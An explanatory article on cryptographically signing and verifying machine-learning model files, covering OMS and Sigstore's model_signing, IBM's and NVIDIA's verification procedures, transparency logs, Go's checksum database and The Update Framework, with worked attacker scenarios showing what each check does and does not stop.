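The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). To check it, the user computes the point (*z*/*s*)*B* + (*r*/*s*)*Q* and tests whether its first coordinate is *r*. A genuine signature passes because *Q* = *xB*, so the sum equals ((*z* + *rx*)/*s*)*B*, which is *kB*. The check uses only public values. An attacker who changes the manifest changes *z* and cannot compute a matching *s* without *x*.

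The argument fails if somebody finds a quick way to compute *x* from *Q*. Outsiders cannot yet rule out that the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 affect ECDSA.

### The "abc" and "hello" files again

In the earlier example, the publisher's model was a file containing "abc", and an attacker replaced it with "hello" and regenerated SHA256SUMS. This time the publisher also creates a key pair and signs the manifest:

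```
openssl ecparam -genkey -name prime256v1 -noout -out key.priv
openssl ec -in key.priv -pubout -out key.pub
openssl dgst -sha256 -sign key.priv -out SHA256SUMS.sig SHA256SUMS
```

The publisher uploads the model, SHA256SUMS and SHA256SUMS.sig, and keeps key.priv. A user who already has a genuine copy of key.pub runs two checks:

```
openssl dgst -sha256 -verify key.pub -signature SHA256SUMS.sig SHA256SUMS
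sha256sum -c SHA256SUMS
```

Both succeed:

```
Verified OK
model.safetensors: OK
```

After the attacker has replaced the file and regenerated the manifest, the second command still prints `OK`, as it did before. The first now prints:

```
Verification failure
```

The publisher signed a manifest whose only hash starts with ba7816bf, and the hash in the attacker's manifest starts with 2cf24dba. The attacker has a few other things to try:

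| What the attacker does | Signature check with the genuine key.pub | Hash check |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the file only | Passes | Fails |
| Replaces the file and the manifest | Fails | Passes |
| Replaces both and signs with a different private key | Fails | Passes |
| Replaces both and deletes the signature | Cannot run | Passes |

At least one check fails or cannot run in every row. But a user who downloads key.pub from the repository is not protected from the third attack, because the attacker can replace that file too. In the last row, the user is safe only if a missing signature counts as a failure. A script that skips the signature check when it finds no signature lets the attacker bypass the check by deleting the signature file.

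### Making an OMS signature

Publishers could sign a SHA256SUMS file by hand for each model, but a common format lets users check every publisher's models with the same program. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes such a format, which covers the weights, configuration, tokenizer and other files with one signature. The free program `model_signing` implements it. Its developers belong to Sigstore, an open-source project that also runs a signing service.

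The program makes a signature as follows:

1. It lists the files in the model's folder, leaving out the signature file and any files it has instructions to ignore.
2. It hashes each file. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, it uses SHA-256 by default and also supports two other hash functions, BLAKE2 and BLAKE3.
3. It writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its hash.
4. It puts the manifest in an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software, and serialises the statement, which means turning it into one exact sequence of bytes.
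5. It signs those bytes and wraps them, together with the signature, in a DSSE envelope. DSSE stands for "Dead Simple Signing Envelope".
6. It puts the envelope in an outer container called a Sigstore bundle, adds a public key or certificate, and saves the result as a single file, such as model.sig.

For the one-file "abc" model, the central part of the statement would look like this, with the hash shortened:

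```
"resources": [
  { "name": "model.safetensors",
    "algorithm": "sha256",
    "digest": "ba7816bf8f01cfea..." }
]
```

Serialisation matters because a signature covers the bytes of a text. Adding a space to this text would not change the information in it, but it would change the hash, and the signature would fail. The envelope avoids this problem by carrying the exact bytes that the publisher signed.

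The statement also contains one root hash, computed from the hashes of all the files. In *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, ralphbean proposes that later signed statements about a model refer to it by this root hash. A company could then sign a test report for one exact set of files without listing them again.

OMS signatures are detached, meaning they are stored in a separate file, and signing doesn't change the model's files. Programs that don't support signatures can still load the model, and the SHA-256 hashes on the hub stay the same.

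A publisher can sign with an ordinary key file, a certificate from a company's own certificate system, or Sigstore's service. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) also describes support for hardware devices that hold the private key. An intruder on the publisher's computer generally cannot copy the key out of such a device, but might make the device sign a malicious manifest while it is connected.

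### Checking the files

To verify a model, the program first checks the signature in the bundle. If the signature is valid, the program hashes the files on the user's disk and compares the resulting manifest with the signed one. The signature check comes first because an attacker could have written the manifest, so the program shouldn't rely on any of it until the check passes.

The library has default settings for hashing and signing but none for verification, so the user has to supply the expected public key, certificate or identity. This is a sound choice because the bundle can contain its own public key, and an attacker who replaced the bundle would include a key that matches the false signature. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) likewise has users decide whether they trust an identity before they validate its signature.

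Once the signature has passed, the result depends on how the folder differs from the manifest:

| Difference | Result |
|---|---|
| A listed file has different contents | Fails |
| A listed file is missing | Fails |
| A listed file has a new name or location | Fails |
| The folder contains an unlisted file | Fails, unless the user turns on `--ignore_unsigned_files` |
| An ignored file has changed | Passes |
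| The folder contains a symbolic link | Stops with an error, unless the user allows links |

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) shows what happens when a file is missing. Red Hat downloaded one of IBM's Granite language models, signed it, and verified it successfully. It then deleted config.json and ran the verification command again, which reported "Signature mismatch". The message is a little misleading, because the manifest's signature was still valid. Verification failed because the folder no longer matched the manifest.

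Verifying the signed manifest is stricter than running `sha256sum -c` or `hf cache verify` because it rejects unlisted files by default. Sigstore's *Releases* describes the option that turns this protection off. The option helps people who keep notes or test results in the model's folder, but it also lets an attacker add files that the model's software will load. For example, some software loads an optional chat template if one is present. An attacker could add a malicious template to a model that had none, and with this option the check would pass.

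Ignored files carry a similar risk. By default, the program ignores only Git's own files and folders, such as .git and .gitattributes, which do not affect how the model behaves. A publisher might also ignore README.md so they can correct the description without signing again. That is mostly harmless, though an attacker could then change its installation instructions. Ignoring a Python file would be a serious mistake, because an attacker could put any code in it.

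A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, possibly outside the model's folder. Hugging Face's local cache uses such links, so verifying a model there requires the option that allows them. The program then hashes the contents of the linked files.

### Why does one signature cover all the files?

A publisher could instead sign each file separately. Red Hat points out that users could then combine signed files that do not belong together, and an attacker could do the same on purpose.

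Suppose a publisher has released two versions of a model and signed each file individually. Version 1 has weights *W*₁ and tokenizer *T*₁, and version 2 has *W*₂ and *T*₂. An attacker with write access puts *W*₂ and *T*₁ in the repository, each with its genuine signature. Both signatures pass, although the publisher never released that combination. If the two tokenizers assign different numbers to the same text, the model will receive the wrong input. An attacker could also combine new weights with an old Python file that has a known security flaw.

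The publisher signs one manifest per version, with one covering *W*₁ and *T*₁ and another covering *W*₂ and *T*₂. A mixture of the two versions matches neither manifest, so verification fails.

If a model has 10 separately signed files and the publisher has released 5 versions, changing every file each time, an attacker can choose among 5^10 (almost 10 million) combinations of files whose signatures are all valid. Signing each version's whole manifest reduces that to the 5 combinations the publisher intended. The attacker can still put back a complete older version with its original signature, and the check will pass.

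Publishers could also prevent mixing by packing everything into one large archive and signing that, as they do for operating-system images. Red Hat objects that users would have to download and check the whole archive even if they needed only part of it, and that the publisher would have to sign and redistribute all of it after changing one configuration file. A manifest lets the publisher upload only the changed file and a new signature.

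### IBM's Granite models

IBM's instructions for verifying its Granite models start with a Git copy of the repository. The user runs three Git LFS commands to make sure it contains the actual weights. Otherwise, the folder might hold only short pointer files, whose hashes would not match the manifest. IBM also tells users not to add, remove or change any files before verifying.

The user then installs `model_signing` and runs this command inside the model's folder. The options are in a different order from IBM's, and `$PROVIDER` stands for the web address of IBM's login service:

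```
python -m model_signing verify sigstore . \
  --identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com \
  --identity_provider "$PROVIDER" \
  --signature model.sig \
  --ignore-paths .git \
  --ignore-paths .gitattributes
```

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `verify sigstore` | Checks a signature that the publisher made through Sigstore |
| `.` | Selects the current folder as the model |
| `--identity` | Gives the email address that the signer must have used |
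| `--identity_provider` | Gives the login service that must have confirmed that address |
| `--signature` | Names the bundle containing the manifest and signature |
| `--ignore-paths` | Leaves out a file or folder that is not part of the model |

IBM could not sign the .git folder in advance because it holds the user's local copy of the repository's history and settings, which can differ between computers. These two options are probably unnecessary, since `model_signing` already ignores Git's files by default, but they do no harm.

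The identity settings matter most. Instead of a public key, the user specifies an email address and the login service that confirms it, and Sigstore's certificate links both to the key that signed the model. Suppose a thief steals the password to IBM's Hugging Face account, replaces the weights and signs the new manifest through Sigstore with a personal Google account. The new signature is mathematically valid, but IBM's command rejects it because the certificate lists the thief's address and Google's login service. Red Hat's demonstration, in which it signed a model that IBM had made, shows how easily someone else can sign a model.

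The user has to get the signer's expected identity from outside the repository, and IBM publishes it on its own website. A user who copied the verification command from the model's description on the hub might copy an attacker's address in place of IBM's.

IBM writes the address in lower case in the text but with capitals in the command. The program requires an exact match, so users should copy the version in the command. IBM also names one version of `model_signing` in the text but installs a newer one in the command. These small slips could make a genuine model fail verification. IBM calls model signing experimental and warns that future changes may break compatibility.

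### NVIDIA's NGC catalogue

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used OMS since March 2025 to sign all the models it publishes on its own hub, the NGC Catalog. NVIDIA calls itself the first major model hub to offer such signatures.

NVIDIA trains or obtains a model, optimises it, packages it and signs it just before publishing. The catalogue then shows a "Signed" badge on the model's page. Users still have to check the signature itself, because an attacker who controlled the website could display the badge on any model.

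NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains how to do this for models that come with NIM, the company's packaged software for running them:

1. Find the exact version of the model that the NIM package uses.
2. Download that version from NGC.
3. Download its signature with a separate command, which saves a file called result.sigstore.
4. Download NVIDIA's public certificate, which contains the public key.
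5. Run `model_signing` with the model, signature and certificate.

A mismatch makes the last command exit with an error code, so a script can refuse to start the model. NIM also compares checksums automatically when it downloads files, but NVIDIA describes the signature check as separate.

The procedure's weak point is step 4, because the certificate comes from the NGC service, like the model and the signature. An intruder with full control of that service could replace all three for a first-time user, though someone who had saved the certificate earlier would notice. NVIDIA also recommends installing `model_signing` in pip's strict mode to guard against a malicious copy of the program.

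NVIDIA's signature identifies NVIDIA as the publisher, which is not always the company that trained the model. One of NVIDIA's examples is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. A valid signature for that model shows that the user has the files NVIDIA published, but not that they are identical to Meta's.

Signing just before publication also leaves earlier steps unprotected. If someone altered the weights between training and packaging, NVIDIA would sign the altered version. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes signing automatically when the training program saves the model, and having hubs check the signature when the publisher uploads the model. Google (2025) also recommends signing during training. Earlier signing would shorten the time in which someone could change the model unnoticed, but a publisher who later compresses or converts the weights has to sign the new files too.

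### How long does hashing take?

Signing a manifest is quick because the manifest is small. Most of the time goes into hashing the weights, which both the publisher and the user have to do. Hashing time grows in proportion to the model's size. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the hash function. The paper lists the model at 8.6 gigabytes, so the slowest hash function processes about 330 megabytes a second. At that rate, a 100-gigabyte model would take about five minutes and a 1-terabyte model about 50.

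Five minutes matters little to someone who downloads a model once, since the download may well take longer. It matters more to a company that wants to check the model each time a server starts.

SHA-256 is hard to speed up for a single file because it processes the file in 64-byte blocks, and each block's calculation needs the previous block's result. The simplest remedy is to hash several files at once on different processor cores, which works well for models the publisher has already split. `model_signing` can also divide a large file into 1-gigabyte shards and hash them in parallel, so a 100-gigabyte file has 100 hashes in the manifest instead of one. Those hashes can't be compared directly with the whole-file hash in Hugging Face's pointer, so a user who wants both checks has to hash the file twice. BLAKE3 can use several cores on one file without shards.

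Fixing a typo in the README of a 500-gigabyte model normally means rehashing the whole model, which edonadei (2025), in *feat*, says can take hours. The developer proposed an addition to `model_signing` that reuses the old hashes and computes new ones only for files the publisher lists as changed.

The proposed method checks the old signature before reusing any hashes. Without that step, an attacker could plant a false manifest and trick the publisher into signing the malicious hashes in it. If the publisher forgets to list a changed file, the new manifest will contain the file's old hash and verification will fail. This failure is inconvenient, but much better than signing a change nobody had reviewed.

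#### Hashing on graphics processors

AI models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which can do thousands of calculations at once. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the weights after the computer has loaded them into the GPU's memory. It mainly uses a Merkle tree:

1. Divide the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hash every block separately.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair.
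3. Repeat step 2 until one hash remains.

If *h*₁ to *h*₄ are the hashes of four blocks, the final value is *H*(*H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄)). Changing any block changes the final value. GPT2-XL has just over a million blocks, and the GPU can hash many of them at once. Combining the results then takes about 20 rounds of pairing.

Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, with Sigstore's ordinary method on a 64-core AMD Threadripper processor. They tested five models, the largest being GPT2-XL. The fastest version of Sentry generally hashed the weights in place, without first copying them into one continuous block of memory.

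| Test | Speed-up over the CPU |
|---|---|
| In-place Merkle tree, all three hash functions, RTX A6000 | 11 to 269 times |
| SHA-256 Merkle tree, all versions of Sentry, RTX A6000 | 1.1 to 30 times |
| In-place SHA-256 Merkle tree, GPT2-XL, A100 data-centre GPU | 52 times |

The 269-fold figure is for SHA3, a newer hash function, on GPT2-XL. The gains for SHA-256 were smaller because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Hashing in place needed 54 megabytes of extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL, while copying the weights first needed another 8.6 gigabytes. Signing the result took about 9 milliseconds, so hashing accounts for nearly all the time.

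The comparison probably overstates the GPU's advantage. Gan and Ghodsi describe the ordinary method as sequential, so most of the processor's 64 cores may have been idle. Hashing shards on all 64 would have narrowed the gap, perhaps by a lot for SHA-256. GPT2-XL is also small by current standards, and the results do not show how Sentry would perform on a model too large for one GPU.

Sentry's model hash covers the weights in the GPU's memory, so the tokenizer, configuration and Python code need a separate check. Hashing after loading is also too late for pickle files, because any malicious code in them would already have run. For safetensors weights, hashing after loading has the advantage of checking the copy that the model will use. It can catch changes made between the disk and the GPU, which an earlier check on the CPU would miss.

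*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, from Intel Labs, applies the same idea to Intel's GPUs, with code for SHA-256 and SHA-384. For models larger than the GPU's memory, it proposes loading and hashing one piece at a time, then combining the hashes in a Merkle tree. According to the paper, this cuts the time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds.

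That is plausible, but the paper supports it with estimates and hardware limits rather than benchmark timings, and the estimates don't agree well. It says a CPU needs several minutes for 100 gigabytes, but its estimate of 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each works out to 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. It also claims the GPU takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but at the paper's figure of 32 gigabytes a second, the connection to the GPU would need about 31 milliseconds to deliver each gigabyte. A company planning to check large models at every start should therefore time the whole process on its own machines, including loading the weights.

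## Where does the verifier get a key or identity it can trust?

A signature protects users only if their copy of the public key is genuine, so the key can't come from the model repository. They need a trust root, which is a key, certificate or identity that they accept before checking anything, and it has to come from somewhere the attacker can't change.

### Replacing the key along with the model

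In the "abc" example, suppose the publisher puts key.pub in the repository to save users the trouble of looking for it. The attacker doesn't have the publisher's private key but can easily make a new one:

```
printf 'hello' > model.safetensors
sha256sum model.safetensors > SHA256SUMS
openssl ecparam -genkey -name prime256v1 -noout -out new.priv
openssl ec -in new.priv -pubout -out key.pub
openssl dgst -sha256 -sign new.priv -out SHA256SUMS.sig SHA256SUMS
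```

The user downloads all four files, runs the same two checks as before and sees:

```
Verified OK
model.safetensors: OK
```

The genuine files produced exactly these lines. The attacker needed three extra commands to sign the manifest. The check also fails to detect the attack if the user copies the expected identity from the model's description.

NVIDIA has a public repository with this layout. It holds 110 "agent skills" (folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents) rather than models. Each skill has an OMS signature, and the root certificate for checking the signatures is in the top folder of the same repository. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* gives a command that downloads the certificate from there. Someone with write access could replace a skill, its signature and the certificate, and a first-time user who followed the instructions would see a successful verification.

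The signatures still protect someone who saved the certificate before an attack, or who gets a skill from another site and the certificate from NVIDIA's repository. NVIDIA describes the signing as an experiment. It could easily fix the weakness by posting the certificate's hash elsewhere on its website. The documentation site for the skills would be a poor choice, since NVIDIA appears to build it from files in the same repository.

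### Long-lived keys and certificates

A publisher can post a public key on its website and use it for years. A user who saves the key once can check every later release, even if an attacker has since taken over the website. But someone who uses models from 30 publishers has to find and save 30 keys.

Certificates reduce the number of keys a user must obtain separately. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a key belongs to a particular party. A user who has the authority's own certificate, called a root certificate, can check the keys of everyone the authority has certified.

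The user also has to check whose certificate it is, because an attacker may hold a valid certificate in another name. In the examples on PyPI's *Model Signing* page, the command for this method takes root certificates but no expected name. The method is therefore safest with a root that certifies only the intended publisher, such as a company's internal authority. If the root belongs to a commercial authority, another customer's signature might also pass.

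A publisher whose key hasn't been stolen can replace it simply by signing the new key with the old one. Users who trust the old key can then accept the new one. After a theft, this method is dangerous because the thief can also sign a replacement key. The publisher then has to revoke the old key, which means telling users to stop accepting it, through a channel the thief doesn't control. A certificate authority can publish a list of revoked certificates, but the list protects only users whose software fetches it.

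Revoking a key also raises the question of whether users can still trust older releases signed with it. Suppose a thief steals a key in June. The publisher's signatures from March are still good, so users want to keep accepting them. But the thief can set a computer's clock back and make a new signature dated March. To tell the two apart, users need a timestamp from someone other than the signer.

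The Coalition for Secure AI notes that traditional signing keys can leak and let attackers sign malicious files. If a publisher uses the same key for five years, attackers have that long to steal it, and a careful attacker may use it long before anyone suspects a theft.

### How does Sigstore replace keys with logins?

Sigstore's signing service avoids long-lived keys by giving the signer a new key for each signature and tying it to an ordinary login. Sigstore's *Threat Model* explains the process with a signer called Alice and a verifier called Bob. When Alice signs a model, the following happens:

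1. Alice logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The provider gives her program a token, which here is a short signed statement of who she is.
2. The program generates a key pair in memory and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token, enters a certificate in a public log and returns it. The certificate links the public key to Alice's email address and her identity provider, and it soon expires.
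4. The program signs the model's manifest with the private key, which it never writes to disk.
5. The program sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's log of signatures. Rekor returns a signed timestamp, and the program saves everything in the bundle next to the model.

Bob may download the model a year later, after the certificate has expired. His program checks that Fulcio issued and logged the certificate, that the certificate names Alice and her provider, and that its key matches the signature. The program then compares Rekor's timestamp with the certificate's validity period. If the certificate was valid from 2:00 to 2:10 and the timestamp is 2:03, the signature passes. If someone recovered the private key the next day, any signature they made with it would get a timestamp outside those ten minutes and fail. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the short lifetime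 is meant to make revocation unnecessary.

As with IBM's Granite models, Bob has to know the signer's exact address and login provider in advance. He also needs a reason to believe that Alice is entitled to sign this model. Sigstore can show that someone logged in as Alice, but not that she works for the publisher. If an automated build system signs the model, Bob needs to know the system's identity instead. On GitHub, this is the web address of the build instructions. Bob's program also needs genuine copies of Sigstore's public keys.

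The next table, based on Sigstore's analysis, shows what an attacker could do after taking over each party that Bob relies on.

| Party under the attacker's control | What the attacker can do | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's login account | Sign anything as Alice | Alice, if she watches the logs |
| Identity provider | Sign as any of its users | Those users, if they watch the logs |
| Fulcio | Sign as anyone at any provider | The people whose names the attacker uses |
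| Rekor | Make a signature from outside a certificate's lifetime look valid, or hide valid signatures | Anyone who checks the log for changes |
| Sigstore's root keys | Impersonate all of Sigstore's services | Possibly people who watch the logs, but Sigstore could not recover |

The model hub isn't in the table because neither its operator nor a thief who has only the publisher's hub password can sign as Alice. This protection is mostly lost if the publisher uses one Google account for everything, since someone who steals that account could reset the hub password by email, upload a malicious model and sign it through Sigstore. Sigstore recommends a second login factor, such as a hardware key, but the login protocol gives it no way to check whether an account has one.

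A publisher can also run its own identity provider. The command in IBM's *Signature verification* instructions accepts only signers who logged in through IBM's service, so an attacker who broke into Google's login system could not sign as IBM.

### Who watches the transparency log?

Fulcio and Rekor both rely on transparency logs, which are public records that anyone can read and the operator can only add to. Each log is a Merkle tree, like the one Sentry builds from a model's weights, but it is built from log entries instead of blocks of weights. The operator signs the final hash, called the root hash.

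Suppose a log has four entries with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄ and root hash *R*₄. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends Bob an inclusion proof made up of two hashes, *h*₄ and *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂). Bob's program hashes the entry to get *h*₃, hashes *h*₃ and *h*₄ together, hashes *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂) together with the result, and compares the final hash with *R*₄. Each additional hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover, so a proof for a log with a billion entries needs only about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

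A second kind of proof, called a consistency proof, shows that the operator hasn't altered old entries. When the log grows to eight entries, its root hash becomes:

> *R*₈ = *H*(*R*₄, *H*(*H*(*h*₅, *h*₆), *H*(*h*₇, *h*₈)))

Someone who saved *R*₄ needs only one more hash, that of the new half of the tree, to confirm that *R*₈ still contains the first four entries. If the operator had changed entry 2, the hash of the new tree's left half would no longer match the saved *R*₄, and the check would fail.

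A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show each to different people. Each log would pass its own consistency checks, so people can discover the fork only by comparing the signed root hashes they received. Independent parties called witnesses can do this routinely. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* announcement describes a redesigned log with witnessing built in.

Neither proof stops an attacker from adding an entry. If a thief logs in as Alice and signs a malicious model, Fulcio issues a certificate, Rekor records the signature, and all of Bob's checks pass. The log contains permanent evidence of the forgery, but Bob can't recognise it because he doesn't know when Alice signs her models. Alice would recognise it if she saw the entry. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that a log's strength is that people can monitor it, and that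 without monitoring the security benefits are much smaller.

Fulcio's operators do not watch for misuse of anyone's identity, so Alice has to do it. Trail of Bits, a security company, has improved rekor-monitor, a free program that looks for new log entries under a chosen identity and can run automatically from a GitHub repository. The company suggested building a website next where people could sign up for alerts. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, rekor-monitor recognised identities in only the most common type of log entry, so a model publisher should make a test signature and confirm that an alert arrives.

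It isn't clear how many signers monitor the log. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports interviews with people who work with Sigstore. Participants valued having a record of signatures, and six mentioned limitations of the log, but only one mentioned the burden of monitoring it. It seems more likely that few of them monitored the log than that the others found monitoring too easy to complain about.

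Even a prompt alert comes after the forgery. Alice can then secure her account, warn users and ask the hub to remove the model, but anyone who downloaded it before her warning already has a malicious file with a valid signature.

### Go's checksum database

Even with Sigstore's public log, someone who controlled Alice's account could sign two different models, and a dishonest hub could give one to Bob and the other to everyone else. Both models would have valid signatures and log entries. Google's claim, made when recommending Sigstore for models, that the log makes it impossible to show different users different versions is therefore too strong.

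The programming language Go has a log that comes much closer to this guarantee. Go's tools save the hash of each module, a package of code that other programmers can use, in a local file named go.sum. They check later downloads of the module against that hash, but this doesn't protect the first download. Cox and Valsorda (2019), in *Proposal*, designed a public database to protect it. They defined a correct download as "the same code everyone else downloads", so module authors don't need keys.

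The first time anyone requests a new version of a module, the database fetches it and records its hash in a transparency log. When another user's computer later downloads that version for the first time, the following happens:

1. The `go` command asks the database for the recorded hash.
2. It checks an inclusion proof for the hash and a consistency proof against the last root hash it saved.
3. It hashes the downloaded module and compares the result with the recorded hash.
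4. If they match, it adds the hash to go.sum. Otherwise, it stops with an error.

The command also stops if the database doesn't answer. Without this rule, an attacker could disable the protection by blocking the connection.

Cox and Valsorda considered having three or five organisations each run a server and accepting a hash if a majority agreed. They rejected this because it would cost more and still leave no evidence if an attacker secretly took over a majority. With a log, an operator who wants to deceive one programmer has to maintain a separate fork for that programmer indefinitely. If the programmer's computer ever sees the real log, the consistency check fails and the two signed root hashes prove that the operator cheated.

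Go's protections "mean nothing if no one is checking", according to *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025). The post describes Source Spotter, an independent program that has checked the database since 2020 for inconsistent answers and for versions with more than one hash. The program also rebuilds Go's own tools from source and compares them with the logged hashes. By October 2025 it had reproduced all 2,672 releases of the tools since version 1.21.0.

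The database can guarantee that everyone gets the same code, but that code may still be malicious. Valsorda's *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules* describes a case in which an attacker published a malicious imitation of a module called BoltDB, then replaced the code on GitHub with a harmless version. The database had recorded the hash of the malicious version, so Go's tools kept installing it, while anyone who read the code on GitHub saw nothing wrong. The database worked as designed, and it preserved evidence of what people had installed despite the attacker's attempt to hide it.

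A similar database for models could record one hash for each model and version. A hub then couldn't serve an altered copy to a single user, and moving a tag to a different commit would cause an error. Someone who stole the publisher's password could still release a malicious model as a new version, which everyone would receive. As with Sigstore, the publisher would have to notice the unexpected entry.

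### What if the hub vouches for the signer?

Most people will not look up a publisher's key or login provider, so hubs have tried to do it for them. Hugging Face shows a "Verified" badge next to some commits, separate from the badge it gives to organisations. The commit badge addresses the problem that Git lets anyone write any author's name in a commit. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example of a stranger committing as Elon Musk.

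To get the "Verified" badge, a publisher signs commits with GPG, a signing program, and uploads the matching public key to their Hugging Face profile. The hub checks each signed commit against the keys in the author's profile. It labels the commit "Verified" if the signature passes and "Unverified" if the hub can't verify the signature. Unsigned commits get no label.

If a thief has an upload token but neither the account password nor the publisher's GPG key, their commits will lack the "Verified" badge. A user could notice this on the website, but an ordinary download proceeds without it. A thief with the password can add a new GPG key to the profile and sign commits with it, and the hub will mark them "Verified". The hub's operator can show the badge on any commit. The same account controls both the model and the expected key, just as it does when the hash is in the repository.

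A user can make the check independent by getting the publisher's key elsewhere and running `git verify-commit`. In a forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user asked whether Hugging Face had a public address where people could download a publisher's keys, as GitHub does. Someone replied that it had no such feature, so a local check could disagree with the badge.

Even a genuine badge may mean less than users expect. A signature on a commit covers every file in the repository, including those added by earlier commits. If an attacker replaces the weights, and the publisher then downloads the repository, fixes a typo in the README and signs the new commit, that commit has a badge and contains the attacker's weights.

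Kaggle took part in an experiment with automatic signing. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), publishers uploaded models as usual, and the hub signed each one with the uploader's Kaggle identity. The hub acted as the identity provider, obtained a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, stored the signature with the model and displayed the result. Users could also download the signature and run `model_signing` themselves.

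If the hub signed each upload under the publisher's account name, verifiers could detect changes that an intruder made on a storage server after the upload. They could also detect an imitator, whose signature would carry a different account name. Signing would not stop someone with the publisher's password or upload token, because the hub would sign the malicious upload as if it came from the publisher. A dishonest hub could sign as any of its users, but a signature that passed independent verification would also appear in Sigstore's log, where the publisher could find it.

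The table compares these arrangements on the assumption that the publisher's website and Sigstore login have separate passwords and that Sigstore users get the expected identity from outside the repository.

| Source of trust | Stops the thief of an upload token? | Stops the thief of the hub password? | Stops a dishonest hub? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public key in the model repository | No | No | No |
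| Public key on the publisher's website | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sigstore with an outside login | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face's commit badge | Only if users notice that it is missing | No | No |
| Kaggle's automatic signing | No | No | No, but the log could expose it |

Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model only if the hub supplies neither the key nor the identity. The Coalition for Secure AI's statement that signing "completely" eliminates this risk is true only in that case. Automatic signing is still worthwhile because it takes no effort from publishers and leaves a public record, but it protects against fewer attackers than a signature the publisher makes independently.

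### The Update Framework

Even if the verifier has the genuine key, an attacker can restore an older release along with its signed manifest, and the original signature will still pass. This is a rollback attack. For example, an attacker could bring back version 1 of a model after the publisher has released version 2 to remove an unsafe Python script.

The Update Framework is a set of rules for distributing software that addresses both rollback and stolen keys. Its specification, from the project known as TUF, divides the signing work among four roles, each with its own keys and its own signed file:

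| Role | What its signed file contains | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for all the roles | Replacing stolen keys |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file that users can download | Detecting altered files |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Preventing mixtures of old and new lists |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot file | Showing that the information is recent |

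Each signed file has a version number and an expiry date. The user's software records the highest version it has received and, as TUF's *Security* page advises, rejects anything older. If the software has received snapshot 7 and an attacker offers snapshot 5, it rejects snapshot 5 even though its signature is valid.

The attacker might instead keep serving snapshot 7 after the publisher has released snapshot 8, so that users never hear about a security fix. This is a freeze attack, and expiry dates limit how long it can last. If the timestamp file expires after a day, a user's software can tell by the next day that it is no longer getting current information, although the attacker can still block the update.

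An automated server has to sign the timestamp file frequently, so the timestamp key stays online, where an intruder could steal it. The thief could use it to prolong a freeze attack, but not to approve a malicious file, because that requires the targets keys. If someone steals a targets key, the holders of the root keys can sign a new root file that removes it. They keep the root keys offline because anyone who controls them can replace all the other keys.

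A role can also require signatures from several keys. Sigstore uses The Update Framework to deliver the public keys of Fulcio and Rekor, and its root has five keyholders at different companies and academic institutions. Three of the five must sign any change to those keys. If each root key had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of a thief getting at least three would be about 1 in 100,000. The chances would not be independent if all five keyholders worked in the same office, which is a good reason to spread them across organisations. If two keys are lost, the holders of the other three can still sign a new root file.

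The Update Framework's specification requires the user's software to ship with the root keys, but explicitly leaves open how users get that software safely the first time. For someone who verifies models through Sigstore, the trust root arrives with the `model_signing` program and its dependencies. Users get the program from PyPI, which an attacker who controls a model repository normally does not control. However, an altered copy of the program could accept any signature.

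`model_signing` relies on The Update Framework for Sigstore's keys but doesn't apply the framework's version rules to models, so it would accept the restored version 1. To apply those rules by hand, a user who has already accepted version 2 can note the date of its signature, which Rekor's timestamp confirms, and refuse anything the publisher signed earlier. A first-time user has no such date and would need to look up the current version on the publisher's website.

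## What does a signed model still leave unprotected?

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key or login signed a particular set of bytes. It doesn't show that those bytes are safe, so a harmful model can pass verification. A signature also covers only the files in its manifest, as they were when the publisher signed them, and it protects only the people who check it.

### How can a harmful model have a valid signature?

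A signature doesn't protect users from a publisher who may be malicious. Mir2k, the account that uploaded GGUF models containing a trojan in November 2026, could have signed them all, and the check would have succeeded for any user who accepted Mir2k's key. Such a user needs to examine the model itself. A scanner can find known malicious code, and behavioural testing, which means running the model on many inputs and studying its outputs, can find harmful behaviour in the weights. Neither is reliable on its own. Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign detector passed ordinary tests because it misread stop signs only when they had a yellow square on them.

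If a thief steals an honest publisher's release key, a verifier can't distinguish the thief's signatures from the publisher's. Scanning may still catch a malicious model, and a separate record of how the publisher built the model would also help. The publisher's training system could create this record by signing the hash of every finished model with its own key. A user who requires both the release signature and the training record will then reject the thief's model, unless the thief has also broken into the training system and can produce both.

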